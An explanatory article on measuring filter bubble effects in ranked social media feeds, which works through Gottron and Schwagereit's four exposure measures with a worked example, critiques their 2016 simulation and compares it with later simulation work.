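# Measuring filter bubble effects in personalised social feeds: friends heard from, vocabulary seen and share of core interests

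## Ranked feeds and the filter bubble claim

A ranked feed, such as Facebook's Feed or the For You page on X, orders social media posts by predicted interest to the user and shows only the top of the list. The older chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A filter bubble, loosely defined, is a possible effect of ranking over time, in which a user keeps seeing the same people and subjects and never learns what the software left out. The term comes from the American activist Eli Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Fifteen years later, researchers still disagree about whether filter bubbles exist, in good part because they have measured different things.

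### How a ranked feed works

A ranked feed starts from a candidate pool, meaning all the posts that could appear at a given moment, before any ranking. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, the pool holds the posts from every person and Page the user is connected to and from every group the user has joined, minus posts that break the rules. X starts from a wider pool. The For You page takes recent posts from followed accounts and adds posts from unfollowed ones, which a separate program finds by searching the whole service for posts that match the user's past activity. (X published this design along with the code, a release that PPC Land (2026) dates to January 2026, and revised it in May.)

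Next the software scores each post. *The Impact of the Filter Bubble* (Gottron and Schwagereit, 2016) simulates a simple version of this step in a social network of 10,000 users, each with a personal filter that works by counting. One variant counts how often the user has rated an author's posts relevant or not relevant, and scores the author's next post by roughly the share rated relevant. An author with no ratings starts at even odds. The other variant keeps the same counts for each word and multiplies the resulting scores for all the words in a post.

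Commercial systems replace the counting with machine learning, but they too predict reactions. On Facebook a quick model first cuts the pool to about 500 posts. Further models, of which Meta counts more than a hundred, then estimate such things as how likely the user is to comment on a post, share it or scroll past it, and the system combines the estimates into one relevance score. On X a single model estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, and the score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Likes and reposts push a post up; a high chance that the user will block or mute the author pushes it down. So "interest", in a ranked feed, mostly means predicted behaviour. (Meta also asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and uses the answers in its predictions.)

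After ranking, a cut-off determines how many of the top posts the user gets to see. Gottron and Schwagereit set it at 20, and their simulated users never saw anything ranked lower. X also selects a set number of top posts. Most Facebook users have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session, so in practice the cut-off is wherever they stop scrolling. Users of a chronological feed also miss posts, but they miss the oldest ones. Evidence of a filter bubble therefore has to come from comparing which posts go unseen in one feed and in another, because unseen posts alone don't show that one exists.

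Both companies also adjust the list for variety. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and removes posts the user has already seen. Meta makes several posts from one Page or group less likely to appear in a row and, after ranking, mixes in recommended posts from outside the user's connections. Researchers studying these services therefore measure any narrowing that remains after these adjustments.

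Finally, the user's reactions, including likes, comments, shares and time spent looking at a post, train the next ranking. This creates a feedback loop in which people can only react to posts they see. In the simulation, once an author's posts fall below a user's cut-off, that user stops rating them, so the filter gets no new data with which to revise a low score. Real services have more ways for an author's posts to reach the user again. For instance, a post can rise because the user's friends liked it, or the user can visit the author's profile. How well these routes work in practice has to be measured.

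### What Pariser claimed

Pariser leans left, and had deliberately befriended some conservatives on Facebook to see the links they posted. He later noticed that they had disappeared from his page. He attributed this to a feedback loop in which he clicked on progressive friends' links more often than on conservative friends' links, and Facebook responded by no longer showing him the conservatives. In his other famous example, from the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends of similar background and politics to search Google for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got investment information.

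Pariser concluded from cases like these that personalisation was creating "a unique universe of information for each of us". He granted that people had always preferred some media to others, but he thought three things were new. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because the service does not disclose what it has assumed about the user. Nobody chooses to enter it the way they would choose a partisan newspaper.

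These stories are thin evidence. The Facebook story concerns one man's feed and leaves out the most important detail, how much the missing friends were posting at the time. The Google story compares two people. The media scholar Axel Bruns (2019) argues in *Filter bubble* that the concept was vague from the start and rested on anecdotes. He also reports that the claim has fared badly for search, where three studies from 2018 found that people with different politics and interests got largely overlapping results. The debate is now about social media, where Bruns found studies on both sides.

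A further problem is that Pariser was worried about several things at once. Albert, Leysen and colleagues separate these worries in their 2026 review, *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*. One is the loss of chance encounters with people or subjects from which somebody learns something. Another is reinforcement. Pariser calls personalised filters a kind of "invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas", and expects them to amplify confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that agrees with what one already believes. A third is about attention. People read stories of sex, power and gossip first, so these stories get through the filter most easily.

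One of these worries can be justified when the others are not. A feed could shrink to one hobby and a dozen people, which would end chance encounters without changing anyone's political opinions. A feed could also carry sensational posts from hundreds of authors on a wide range of subjects, which would justify the worry about attention even though nothing had narrowed. Anyone testing for "the" filter bubble has to say which of these effects would count as one.

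### Selection by software and selection by people

People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. "Echo chamber" is the older term in this debate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised it in 2001 but, according to Bruns, never defined it clearly either. The Reuters Institute's 2022 literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, defines an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that magnifies the messages inside it and insulates them from rebuttal, whatever caused the enclosure. It defines a filter bubble as an echo chamber created by ranking software without any active choice by the user. Bruns leaves software out of both definitions. For him, a group forms an echo chamber when its members connect mainly with one another, and a filter bubble when they communicate mainly with one another. A filter bubble in this sense could arise in a purely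 chronological feed.

When measuring feeds, it helps to reserve "filter bubble" for selection by software and "echo chamber" for selection by people through their choices and ties. If a user follows forty accounts that all support the same party, even a chronological feed will be one-sided because of whom the user follows. If the forty accounts are evenly split between two parties but a ranked feed shows posts from only one side, the software has made the feed one-sided.

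The software in the second case may well have learned its preference from the user's own clicks, as in Pariser's story. Albert and colleagues distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles by what mainly drives them. The user mainly drives an echo chamber, by returning to agreeable content and like-minded peers, while the recommender system mainly drives a filter bubble, even if the user contributes. This distinction is sensible, but the two contributions are still not easy to separate in data.

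The terms also differ in scope. The Reuters Institute points out that data from a single platform can never establish that someone lives in an echo chamber, since the same person may watch the BBC in the evening. Measuring one feed can show that the feed is narrow, but not whether the person's information is narrow overall.

### Three kinds of bubble in the research

Even researchers who use "filter bubble" to mean selection by software measure different things. Albert and colleagues searched four databases for empirical work on filter bubbles and narrowed 626 distinct papers to 116 relevant ones. They coded 40 of those in detail, recording where each study looked for the bubble and what it treated as the cause, and found three recurring types.

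An algorithmic exposure bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows. Michiels and colleagues (2023), for example, measured the range of topics and political positions in the articles that two news websites recommended. A user-behaviour-narrowing bubble is a narrowing of what people do with the recommendations, such as what they click, watch or come back to. Anwar and colleagues (2024) measured the diversity of what their simulated users consumed. A preference-reinforcement bubble is a narrowing or hardening of what people want or believe. Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of four ranking algorithms on users' preferences in a simulation. They also measured exposure, so a single study can fall under more than one type.

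The reviewers chose the 40 papers in rounds, looking for variety, and stopped when new papers added no new categories. The sample is therefore not representative and cannot be used to estimate how common each type is, but the review does explain how two careful studies can reach opposite verdicts. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops\*”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists published measures that show the same mixture. One is the average political slant of the videos YouTube recommends, which concerns exposure. Another is the share of a person's news visits that go to sites of the opposite slant, which concerns behaviour. A third is the distance between a person's opinion and those of their neighbours in a simulated network, which concerns belief. These measures need not move together, since a service could widen what it shows while its users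 kept clicking the same few things.

Gottron and Schwagereit proposed their measures ten years before this classification, at a time when they knew of no existing metrics for filter bubble effects. All four belong with the algorithmic exposure bubble, because they describe the posts a feed shows, whatever the user then makes of them:

- Active social context is the share of a user's friends (accounts the user is connected to or follows) who wrote at least one post shown in one refresh of the feed.
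- Turnover is how far that circle of friends changes between refreshes, which separates a feed that rotates through many people from one that keeps showing the same few.
- Active vocabulary is the share of all the words in use that appear in the posts shown.
- Core-interest share is the fraction of the posts shown that fall within the user's main interests.

A fall in any of the first three suggests narrowing. The core-interest share is harder to interpret, as its inventors acknowledged. A high value means that the feed shows people fewer posts they don't care about, but also fewer on subjects at the edge of their interests. Of Pariser's worries, these measures come closest to capturing the loss of chance encounters. They don't measure whether a post is sensational or which side of an argument it takes.

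### Three views on narrowing

One view is that ranking narrows the feed. The main argument for this view is a feedback loop in which software that learns from reactions favours whatever got reactions before, while the posts it hides cannot get any. Gottron and Schwagereit saw narrowing in their simulation as soon as users began to favour some topics over others.

The opposing view is that ranking widens what people see, or at least matters less than what they choose for themselves. The Reuters Institute concludes from studies in Britain and several other countries that selection by search engines and social media generally leads to slightly more diverse news use. It also concludes that the people in echo chambers are mostly a small, highly partisan minority who opted in. These findings are the opposite of what Pariser predicted, but they concern news and the sources people use across the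 internet, so they do not directly contradict a claim about how many friends appear in a feed.

The remaining view, from Stray and colleagues, is that a limit on what people see matters only if it changes their beliefs, preferences or emotions, and that many studies don't examine whether it does. They propose that researchers track what a system shows, what users engage with and what users think, and test whether each affects the next. The four measures cover only what the system shows.

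## Four measures of narrowing and how to calculate them

Calculating these measures requires a record of the posts a feed showed at each refresh, the author of each post, and a list of the user's friends. The core-interest share also requires an estimate of the user's interests, which is the hardest input to obtain. Gottron and Schwagereit define some of the measures in symbols and some only in words, so researchers need to complete a few definitions before applying them.

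In this invented example, Nora has ten friends, and her feed shows five posts per refresh. Two possible feeds, A and B, show her the same posts from three friends at the first refresh. At the second, feed A shows posts from the same three friends, while feed B shows posts from three others.

| First refresh, both feeds | Second refresh, feed A | Second refresh, feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: hill climb Sunday | Ann: Sunday bike climb | Dee: gravel ride photos |
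| Ann: new bike wheels | Ann: new hill record | Dee: puncture repair kit |
| Ben: lentil soup recipe | Ben: fresh lentil bread | Eve: film festival tickets |
| Ben: fresh bread today | Ben: soup recipe today | Eve: director wins prize |
| Cal: race results tonight | Cal: vote results tonight | Fay: mayor debate tonight |

### Friends heard from

For a single user *a*, active social context is the number of different people whose posts appear, divided by the number of friends:

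```
ASC(a) = |A(filtered_a)| / |FRIENDS(a)|
```

Here filtered_a is the set of posts that passed the cut-off for that user, A(filtered_a) is the set of people who wrote them, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Ann wrote two of the posts in the first refresh but counts once. Nora hears from three of her ten friends at every refresh, whichever feed she has, so her ASC is always 0.3.

For a whole community of N users, the measure is the plain average, in which a user with ten friends counts as much as a user with a thousand:

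```
ASC = (1/N) × sum of ASC(a) over all users
```

The numerator counts all authors, whether or not they are friends. This made no difference in the simulation because every post came from a friend. On X's For You page, however, someone who follows ten accounts and sees posts from twelve strangers would get an ASC of 1.2. For feeds like this, the researcher should count only authors who are friends.

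The number of posts a user sees also limits their ASC. Five posts can come from at most five people, so Nora's ASC can't exceed 0.5. A user with 500 friends who sees 20 posts can't have an ASC above 0.04.

A low ASC can hide a circle of friends that changes at every refresh, so Gottron and Schwagereit also calculate the same share over a longer window, for example the last ten refreshes:

```
ASC_h(a) = |A(all posts shown to a in the last h refreshes)| / |FRIENDS(a)|
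```

Over a window of two refreshes, feed A still shows only Ann, Ben and Cal, so its ASC_h is 0.3. Feed B shows six people, so its ASC_h is 0.6. The two feeds have the same ASC, so the difference between them appears only over the longer window.

For turnover itself there is no published formula, only the advice to compare ASC with ASC_h. The obvious comparison is the ratio, which is 1 for feed A and 2 for feed B. But the highest possible ratio depends on the length of the window and on ASC itself, because nobody can hear from more than all of their friends. A user with an ASC of 0.6 can't reach a ratio of 2 over two refreshes. One way round this (not in the paper) is to express the observed change as a fraction of the largest change possible:

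```
turnover = (ASC_h − ASC) / (min(1, h × ASC) − ASC)
```

ASC here is the user's average over the h refreshes, and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Feed A scores 0 and feed B scores 1. The formula does not work if the user hears from every friend at every refresh, but then there is no turnover to measure.

A turnover somewhat below 1 is not a sign of favouritism. Suppose that a feed picked three of Nora's friends at random at each refresh. The chance that a given friend would be absent from both refreshes is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so on average she would hear from 51% of her friends, which gives a turnover of 0.7.

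### Words seen

Gottron and Schwagereit print no formula for active vocabulary. They state only that it works in an equivalent way to active social context, with a version for one refresh (AV) and one for a longer window (AV_h). The natural reading is:

```
AV(a) = |W(filtered_a)| / |V|
```

W(filtered_a) is the set of different words in the posts shown, and V is the set of all words in use. Suppose everyone on Nora's small network uses 100 different words in total. Her first refresh contains 15 different words, so AV is 0.15. The second refresh also contains 15 in either feed, so AV is again the same for both. Over both refreshes, feed A adds only "record" and "vote" to the words she had already seen, which makes 17 words and an AV_h of 0.17. Feed B repeats only "tonight", so it reaches 29 words and an AV_h of 0.29.

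The paper is less clear about what V should contain. ASC divides by the number of the user's own friends, so a strict parallel would divide by the number of different words in the user's own candidate pool. But the paper seems to mean the whole network's vocabulary, since a footnote explains that a few messages can cover only a small fraction of it. In the simulation the vocabulary has 10,000 words and each message has 10, so a refresh of 20 messages can contain at most 200 different words, or 2% of the total, and ten refreshes can contain at most 20%. (These percentages are calculated here, not taken from the paper.) An AV of 1.5% may therefore be close to the maximum, so an AV is informative only when compared with that of another feed.

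Counting words in real text requires some decisions that were unnecessary in the simulation, which used artificial words. These include whether "bike" and "bikes" are one word or two, whether to count "the", and what to do with links, names and misspellings. Any sensible choices will do for comparing two feeds, as long as they are the same for both.

### Posts from core interests

The core-interest share has the simplest formula of the four:

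```
CR(a) = |core_a| / |filtered_a|
```

Here core_a is the set of posts shown that belong to the user's core interests. The difficulty is in deciding which posts those are.

Gottron and Schwagereit use a topic model, a statistical method that describes texts as mixtures of subjects. Theirs is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced as an account of how a text might come about. A topic, in this model, is a list of words with a probability for each. "Wheels" might have a high probability in a cycling topic and a very low one in a cooking topic. A text has its own mixture of topics, say 70% cycling and 30% cooking. To produce each word, the model picks a topic at random according to the mixture and then picks a word at random from that topic. The probability of a given word *w* is therefore a weighted average over topics:

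```
p(w) = sum over topics z of  p(w | z) × p(z)
```

The term p(z) is the topic's share of the mixture, and p(w | z) is the probability of the word within that topic. Word order does not affect the model, and the researcher must set the number of topics in advance.

In the simulation, the model gives each user a random mixture of 100 topics at the start and generates their messages from it, so the researchers know every user's interests exactly. With real posts, they would have to run the model in reverse, estimating from the words which topics and mixtures most plausibly produced them. Blei and colleagues claim only that the resulting topics are useful for describing which words go together, and a topic may or may not match what a person would call an interest.

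A user's core topics are those that together cover 80% of their mixture, presumably counting from the largest down. If Nora's mixture is 50% cycling, 30% cooking, 15% elections and 5% film, her core topics are cycling and cooking, while elections and film are peripheral. A post is core if the odds that she would have written it purely from her core topics, rather than purely from her peripheral ones, are greater than 2.

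The paper gives the odds in words only. With the word probabilities from LDA, one way to write them out is:

```
odds(post) = product over the words w of  p_core(w) / p_peripheral(w)
```

p_core(w) is the weighted average of w's probability in each core topic, with the core topics' weights scaled up to add to 1. p_peripheral(w) is the same average over the peripheral topics. If "race" makes up 4.8% of the words in the cycling topic and never occurs in cooking, its probability under Nora's core topics is (0.5 × 0.048 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.8 = 0.03.

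Most of the posts in the example are easy to class, but Cal's "race results tonight" could be about a bicycle race or an election. Say that the three words have these probabilities:

| Word | Core topics | Peripheral topics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| race | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| results | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| tonight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The odds are 1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is below 2, so the post is peripheral. The other four posts in the first refresh are about cycling and cooking, so CR is 4/5, or 0.8. Feed A has the same CR at the second refresh, so its average is 0.8. Feed B's CR drops to 2/5 at the second refresh because only Dee's two posts are core, so its average is 0.6.

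A second reading of the rule gives a different answer for Cal's post. It leaves the weights as they are because Nora writes about her core topics four times as often as about the rest. Each word then multiplies the odds by a further 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a three-word post, the combined factor is 64, which raises the odds from 0.75 to 48 and makes the post core. For a ten-word post, the factor is about a million. The choice of reading probably mattered little in the simulation, where each topic concentrates on a small set of words and topics rarely overlap. Real topics share many words, so anyone who applies the rule to real posts should state which version they used.

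With their settings, Gottron and Schwagereit found that more than 90% of a user's own messages counted as core to that user's interests, compared with between 5% and 20% of a random other user's messages. They say the exact settings matter little as long as the decision is consistent.

Consistency is harder to get from real posts. LDA relies on words that occur together, and short posts contain few of them. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data*, describe the usual modern alternative, BERTopic, which converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then groups posts with similar numbers. On social media it tends to produce too many topics, many of them overlapping, so they had language models merge the closest pairs. In one example using Donald Trump's tweets, this reduced 48 topics to 25. The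 number of topics affects CR. If the software splits cycling into road racing, repairs and touring, one of the three may fall outside the 80% and be counted as peripheral, although neither the user nor the feed has changed.

Repeated runs of the same method can also group posts differently. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon radicalisation damages relationships, sorted 12,747 posts into 50 topics three times with each of three methods. It scored the agreement between runs on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. BERTopic scored 0.87, a method built on the small language model GPT-4o mini scored 0.53, and LDA scored 0.14. These scores come from one dataset, and *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) reports no definite answer on whether language models or older methods do better overall. Still, a researcher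 who used LDA to re-estimate the topics between measuring feed A and feed B could get a difference in CR caused only by the re-estimation. It is safer to estimate the topics once and use the same assignments for every feed compared.

CR also says nothing about how many subjects a feed covers, only how many of the posts fall within the user's favourites. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of later measures, give one that fills this gap. Entropy is low when a few topics take up most of the feed and highest when all topics have equal shares:

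```
H = − sum over topics of  p × log(p)
```

Here p is a topic's share of the posts shown. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of topics puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Over two refreshes, feed A is 40% cycling, 40% cooking and 20% elections, which gives 0.76. Feed B is 40% cycling and 20% each of cooking, elections and film, which gives 0.96. Entropy and CR agree that feed B is broader, but the two measures can disagree. A feed with only film posts, a subject Nora cares less about, would score 0 on both, which is the broadest possible result by CR and the narrowest by entropy.

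The survey also covers change over time. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the topic shares at one refresh with those at the next:

```
D = sum over topics of  p_now × log(p_now / p_next)
```

The measure is 0 for feed A, whose shares stay the same. For feed B it is infinite, because cooking has a share of 40% at the first refresh and none at the second, so the formula divides by zero. With only five posts per refresh this will happen very often, so a researcher has to pool many refreshes or add a small amount to every share.

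### Why precision belongs beside them

A feed that picked posts at random would do well on most of these measures, but it would be a poor feed. Gottron and Schwagereit therefore also report precision, a standard measure from research on search engines. It captures the benefit that ranking is supposed to bring:

```
precision(a) = |relevant_a| / |filtered_a|
```

This is the share of the posts shown that the user rates as relevant, and the researchers average it over all users. (They call the result "average precision". In the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter, that term has its more usual meaning, a score that also depends on how near the top of the list the relevant items appear.)

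Precision differs from CR because people don't like every post on their favourite subjects, or dislike every post on other ones. In the simulation a user rates a core post as relevant with one fixed probability and a peripheral post with another. It follows, although the paper doesn't write it out, that on average:

```
precision = CR × p_core + (1 − CR) × p_peripheral
```

If Nora finds 90% of core posts relevant and 20% of the others, feed A has an expected precision of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and feed B has 0.62. Over the two refreshes, feed A shows Nora fewer friends, fewer different words and more posts from her core interests than feed B does, but she would rate more of its posts as relevant. Someone who saw only the four measures would not know that feed B's extra breadth came with fewer relevant posts.

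Precision is also hard to interpret by itself. If Nora considered 90% of all posts relevant, both feeds would score 0.9 regardless of the ranking, and if she considered almost none relevant, both would score close to 0. Precision reflects the quality of the ranking only when her two probabilities are far apart.

It is most useful for comparing two ways of ranking. If both achieve about the same precision but one shows posts from far fewer friends, the additional narrowing has not benefited the user. Gottron and Schwagereit compare their author-based and word-based filters in this way.

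### Why the researchers split users into five groups

An average over a whole community can hide large differences between its members. To find out who is affected most, Gottron and Schwagereit sort users by their number of connections and divide them into five groups, each of which holds 20% of all the connections in the network. The groups are therefore very unequal in size. In a network that grows the way theirs does, with newcomers tending to link to people who already have many links, the top group should contain fewer than 5% of the users and the bottom group more than a third. (This is a rough calculation from the standard formula for such networks, not a figure from the paper.)

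The number of connections matters because it determines the size of the candidate pool. Suppose that one user's friends have written 30 posts, 8 of them on the user's core interests, and that another user's friends have written 600, 160 of them core, which is the same proportion. If the feed shows 20 posts, a filter that ranks every core post first gives the first user a CR of only 0.4, because it runs out of core posts after eight. For the second user, it can fill all 20 places with core posts, giving a CR of 1. The researchers similarly explain that well-connected users in their simulation had narrower feeds because the filter had so many posts to choose from that it had less need to include anything else.

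Precision has the same problem. As the Stanford NLP Group notes, precision in a list of fixed length "does not average well", because it depends strongly on how many relevant items exist. ASC depends even more directly on how many friends a user has, because that number limits the highest possible score. A user with 20 friends could hear from all of them in a refresh of 20 posts, while a user with 200 could hear from a tenth at most. A researcher who compares a well-connected user with a poorly connected one therefore learns little about the ranking unless they also compare each with a similar user on a different feed.

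Another reason Gottron and Schwagereit looked at the top group separately is that its members are the hubs of the network and tend to be influential. If ranking gives them a one-sided picture, they may pass it on to the many people connected to them.

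## The case that ranking narrows what people see

Ranking can turn a slight preference into a large difference in what somebody sees. Suppose that Nora would like 60% of Ann's posts and 50% of Ben's. A feed that has room for only one of them, and always picks the one she is more likely to like, will always show her Ann's posts and never Ben's. The feed's estimate of how much she likes Ben's posts then stays the same, because Nora can't react to posts she doesn't see. If this argument is right, a short list and a score based on past reactions are enough to narrow what a user sees, even if she is open-minded and the company doesn't want to isolate her.

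Gottron and Schwagereit built their simulation to see how large such effects could become across a whole community. It shows what ranking does under a particular set of assumptions. Its users, friendships and messages are all artificial, so it is not evidence about Facebook or X today.

### How the simulation works

The network starts with ten simulated users, or agents, who are all friends with one another. The other 9,990 join one at a time, and each makes five friends among those already there. An agent with twice as many friends is twice as likely to be chosen. Under this rule, known as preferential attachment, agents have ten friends on average, but about two thirds have eight or fewer. (Both figures follow from the rule and are not in the paper.) Friendships never change, and agents form them without regard to shared interests.

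Agents' interests never change, and the settings keep them focused. The largest of the 100 topics in an agent's mixture makes up roughly 60% of it on average, as calculated from those settings.

In each round, every agent writes an average of 2.42 messages, which the researchers estimated from statistics on daily tweets per person. The messages go to all the writer's friends. Each agent's filter shows it up to 20 messages, and the agent's ratings of them update the filter. A run lasts 100 rounds, by which point the results had stabilised in preliminary tests.

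Gottron and Schwagereit had no data on how often people like posts on their favourite subjects or on other subjects. They therefore tried every combination of the two probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 settings. They ran every setting with each filter, generating a new network and new interests for each run. Agents favour their core interests in 210 settings, favour peripheral subjects in 210, and have no preference in 21. The settings in which agents favour peripheral subjects are a useful check on whether the filter follows the ratings, even if such people seem unlikely.

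### The two filters

The formula for the word-based filter has two steps:

```
score(word)    = (relevant + C) / (relevant + not_relevant + 2C)
score(message) = product of score(word) over the words in the message
```

Of the messages containing the word, "relevant" is the number the agent has rated relevant and "not_relevant" is the number it has rated not relevant. C is a constant that prevents a score of exactly 0 or 1 after only a few ratings. The paper gives no value for it.

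The author-based filter applies the same fraction to people:

```
score(message) = (relevant + C) / (relevant + not_relevant + 2C)
```

The counts now cover all the messages by that author that the agent has rated. If C = 1 and Nora has rated three of Ann's four posts and one of Ben's four as relevant, Ann scores 4/6 (0.67) and Ben 2/6 (0.33). Fay, whose posts Nora has never seen, scores 1/2. The filter therefore ranks Ann first, then Fay, then Ben.

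The author-based filter gives the same score to everything Ann writes, including posts on subjects Nora has never liked. The word-based filter can pick out Ben's one post about cycling and leave the others. However, it multiplies the score by a number below 1 for every word, so long posts score lower than short ones. This made no difference in the simulation, where all messages had ten words, but anyone reusing the filter on real posts would need to correct for length.

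### What happened to the feeds

With the word-based filter, the core-interest share (CR), averaged over the whole community, reached at most 73%. By comparison, 5% to 20% of a random other agent's messages count as core. When agents favoured peripheral subjects, CR fell to as little as 13%, so the filter followed the ratings and had no built-in bias towards core topics.

The pattern between these extremes is the simulation's best support for the narrowing view. CR changes steeply where the two probabilities are about equal and levels off on either side, so an agent with a moderate preference for its core interests got much the same feed as one with an extreme preference. Nora had the same problem with Ann and Ben on a smaller scale, because a ranking depends on which score is higher, not on how much higher it is.

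The effect was stronger for well-connected agents. In the most connected group, CR (the share of posts seen that were about core interests) reached about 87% when agents favoured their core interests and dropped to about 4% when they favoured their other interests. Gottron and Schwagereit write that these agents "hardly get to see messages from outside their core field of interest". At 87%, two or three posts in every 20 come from outside that field.

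By this measure, the author-based filter narrowed feeds slightly less, with a CR of 80% in the top group, but it narrowed them much more on the other measures. With this filter, the share of friends heard from over several rounds (ASC_h) dropped as soon as agents gave any positive ratings. With the word-based filter, the share was generally higher and declined more slowly, and it stayed fairly high unless agents rated more than about 60% of messages as relevant. The long-window vocabulary measure (AV_h) showed a similar gap between the filters.

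The extra loss of friends and words did not bring better precision, which was comparable for the two filters. If anything, the word-based filter should have been somewhat more precise. In the extreme case where agents like every core message and no others, precision equals CR, so in the top group it would be 87% for the word-based filter and 80% for the other. Gottron and Schwagereit concluded that ranking by content looked like the better option, but they wanted others to confirm this with different algorithms.

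They found it intriguing that a word-based filter preserves more of the vocabulary than one that ignores words. The likely reason is that agents in this model have very distinctive vocabularies. Each writes mostly about one or two topics, and a small set of words dominates each topic. The paper's settings imply that two words picked at random from one agent's messages match about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for words from two different agents. Dropping a friend from the feed therefore removes most of the words that only this friend's topics would have supplied, and the friends who remain keep repeating their own. The word-based filter can show messages from anyone who mentions a favoured subject, and those messages also bring in words from the sender's other topics.

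Real people share far more of their vocabulary than these agents do, since everyone writes "today" and "good". Losing a friend should therefore remove fewer words from a real feed. The difference depends on how varied the user's friends are.

### Limits and flaws

Gottron and Schwagereit found that, on average, users still received messages from outside their core interests. Users could retrain the filter by rating those messages as relevant, so the researchers did not claim that anyone was trapped in a filter bubble. They also acknowledged that they had tested only two filters and had kept the network fixed. They planned to try networks that change, and networks in which people befriend others with similar interests.

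That last change, making friendships independent of interests, could matter a great deal. If most of Nora's friends were cyclists, even a chronological feed would be mostly about cycling, and ranking would have less variety to remove. In the simulation, ranking has about as much to remove as it could have.

The model has three further problems that the paper does not discuss. The analysis below is new and based on the formulas and settings printed in the paper.

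The simulation has no neutral feed to compare with. The corner of the plots where agents never rate anything as relevant can't serve as one, because the author formula still favours some friends over others. With C = 1, a friend whose posts Nora has never seen scores 1/2, while a friend whose posts she has seen four times without liking any scores 1/6. The filter therefore ranks people it has never shown above people it has already shown, and so rotates through all her friends. This spreads attention more evenly than chance would. When ASC_h falls sharply at the first sign of positive feedback, part of the fall comes from this artificially high starting point.

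If Nora instead likes everything, a friend seen four times scores 5/6 and beats anyone unseen, so the filter sticks with whoever came first although she has no favourites. Because the starting score is 1/2 in both filters, each tends to try new people or words for users who like less than half of what they see, and to repeat old ones for users who like more than half. This may be why the word-based filter kept a broad circle of friends until the share of positive ratings passed 60%. The remedy is to run the same network with 20 messages chosen at random, and again with the newest 20, and compare the results.

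Another problem is that the printed settings leave the filter little to do. An average agent with ten friends should receive about 24 messages per round, for 20 places. Most agents have fewer friends than that, and an agent with eight or fewer would normally see everything. Yet the reported CR values require a great deal of filtering:

| | Agent with the average number of friends | Agent with the top group's average |
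|---|---|---|
| Friends | 10 | about 58 |
| Messages received per round | 24 | about 140 |
| Core messages among them, if 20% are core | 5 | 28 |
| Highest possible CR with 20 places | about 25% | 100% |
| Highest CR reported for the whole community or the top group | 73% | 87% |

All the rows except the last are calculated from the settings. The top group's result is plausible, because its members have enough core messages to fill most of the 20 places. The community's average is implausible, because even if a fifth of all incoming messages were core (the upper end of the paper's range), a perfect filter could raise the average CR across the network to only about a quarter.

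The pseudocode, the paper's outline of the program, suggests an explanation. It adds new messages to each agent's inbox in every round and never empties it. After 100 rounds an average agent would have some 2,400 messages to choose from, and a CR of 73% would be easy to reach. But the pseudocode is not entirely reliable. Taken literally, another line would count every message shown as relevant as soon as the agent liked one of them, and a filter trained that way could hardly have produced the reported results. The lack of a step that empties the inbox may also be a mistake in the pseudocode, in which case the agents must have received more messages than the settings imply, or a larger share of core ones. It is unclear from the paper which explanation is right.

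A growing inbox would especially reduce the number of friends shown by the author-based filter, which ranks each friend's messages as a block. If the inbox starts empty in every round, a friend supplies two or three messages, so about eight friends fill the 20 places. If old messages remain, one prolific, highly ranked friend could fill all 20 places after eight or nine rounds, and the pseudocode doesn't prevent the filter from showing the same messages again. The finding that ranking by author loses more friends would probably hold in a corrected version, since ranking in blocks always favours fewer people, but the size of the effect might change.

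The third problem is that the comparison between filters is imprecise. Each filter was evidently run once per setting, with a different network and different interests each time, so some of the difference between neighbouring points is chance. The smooth plateaus suggest that chance had little effect on the overall pattern, but it would take repeated runs to show whether small gaps such as 87% against 80% are reliable.

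The result for well-connected users holds up best, because their filters had enough messages to choose from in every round, whether or not old messages piled up. In this respect, they also resemble users of a large platform more than the average agent does. Facebook reported in 2013 that an average of 1,500 stories were available per visit, of which it prioritised about 300, according to Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*. If a filter needs plenty of messages to become selective, most people on such a service have enough.

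### What later simulations changed

Perra and Rocha supplied the missing baseline with a simulation of 100,000 users, who each hold one of two opinions, A or B, and post it to their friends. Each user sees 20 posts, and the rest are deleted. Users then adopt an opinion with a probability equal to its share of the posts they saw. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the 20: at random, oldest first, newest first, and with the user's current opinion first.

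When 20% of users held opinion A at the start, that share stayed stable under the first three orders. Ranking by the user's own opinion cut it to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network. The cut-off was the same in all four cases, so the difference came from the ranking. This is cleaner evidence that ranking narrows what people see than anything in the 2016 simulation, although the filter is cruder because it puts agreeing posts first and does not learn from ratings. When the two opinions started equal, no order changed their overall shares. In tightly knit networks, however, like-minded users ended up in clusters, and when users saw only five posts, the random and newest-first orders polarised them more than ranking by opinion did.

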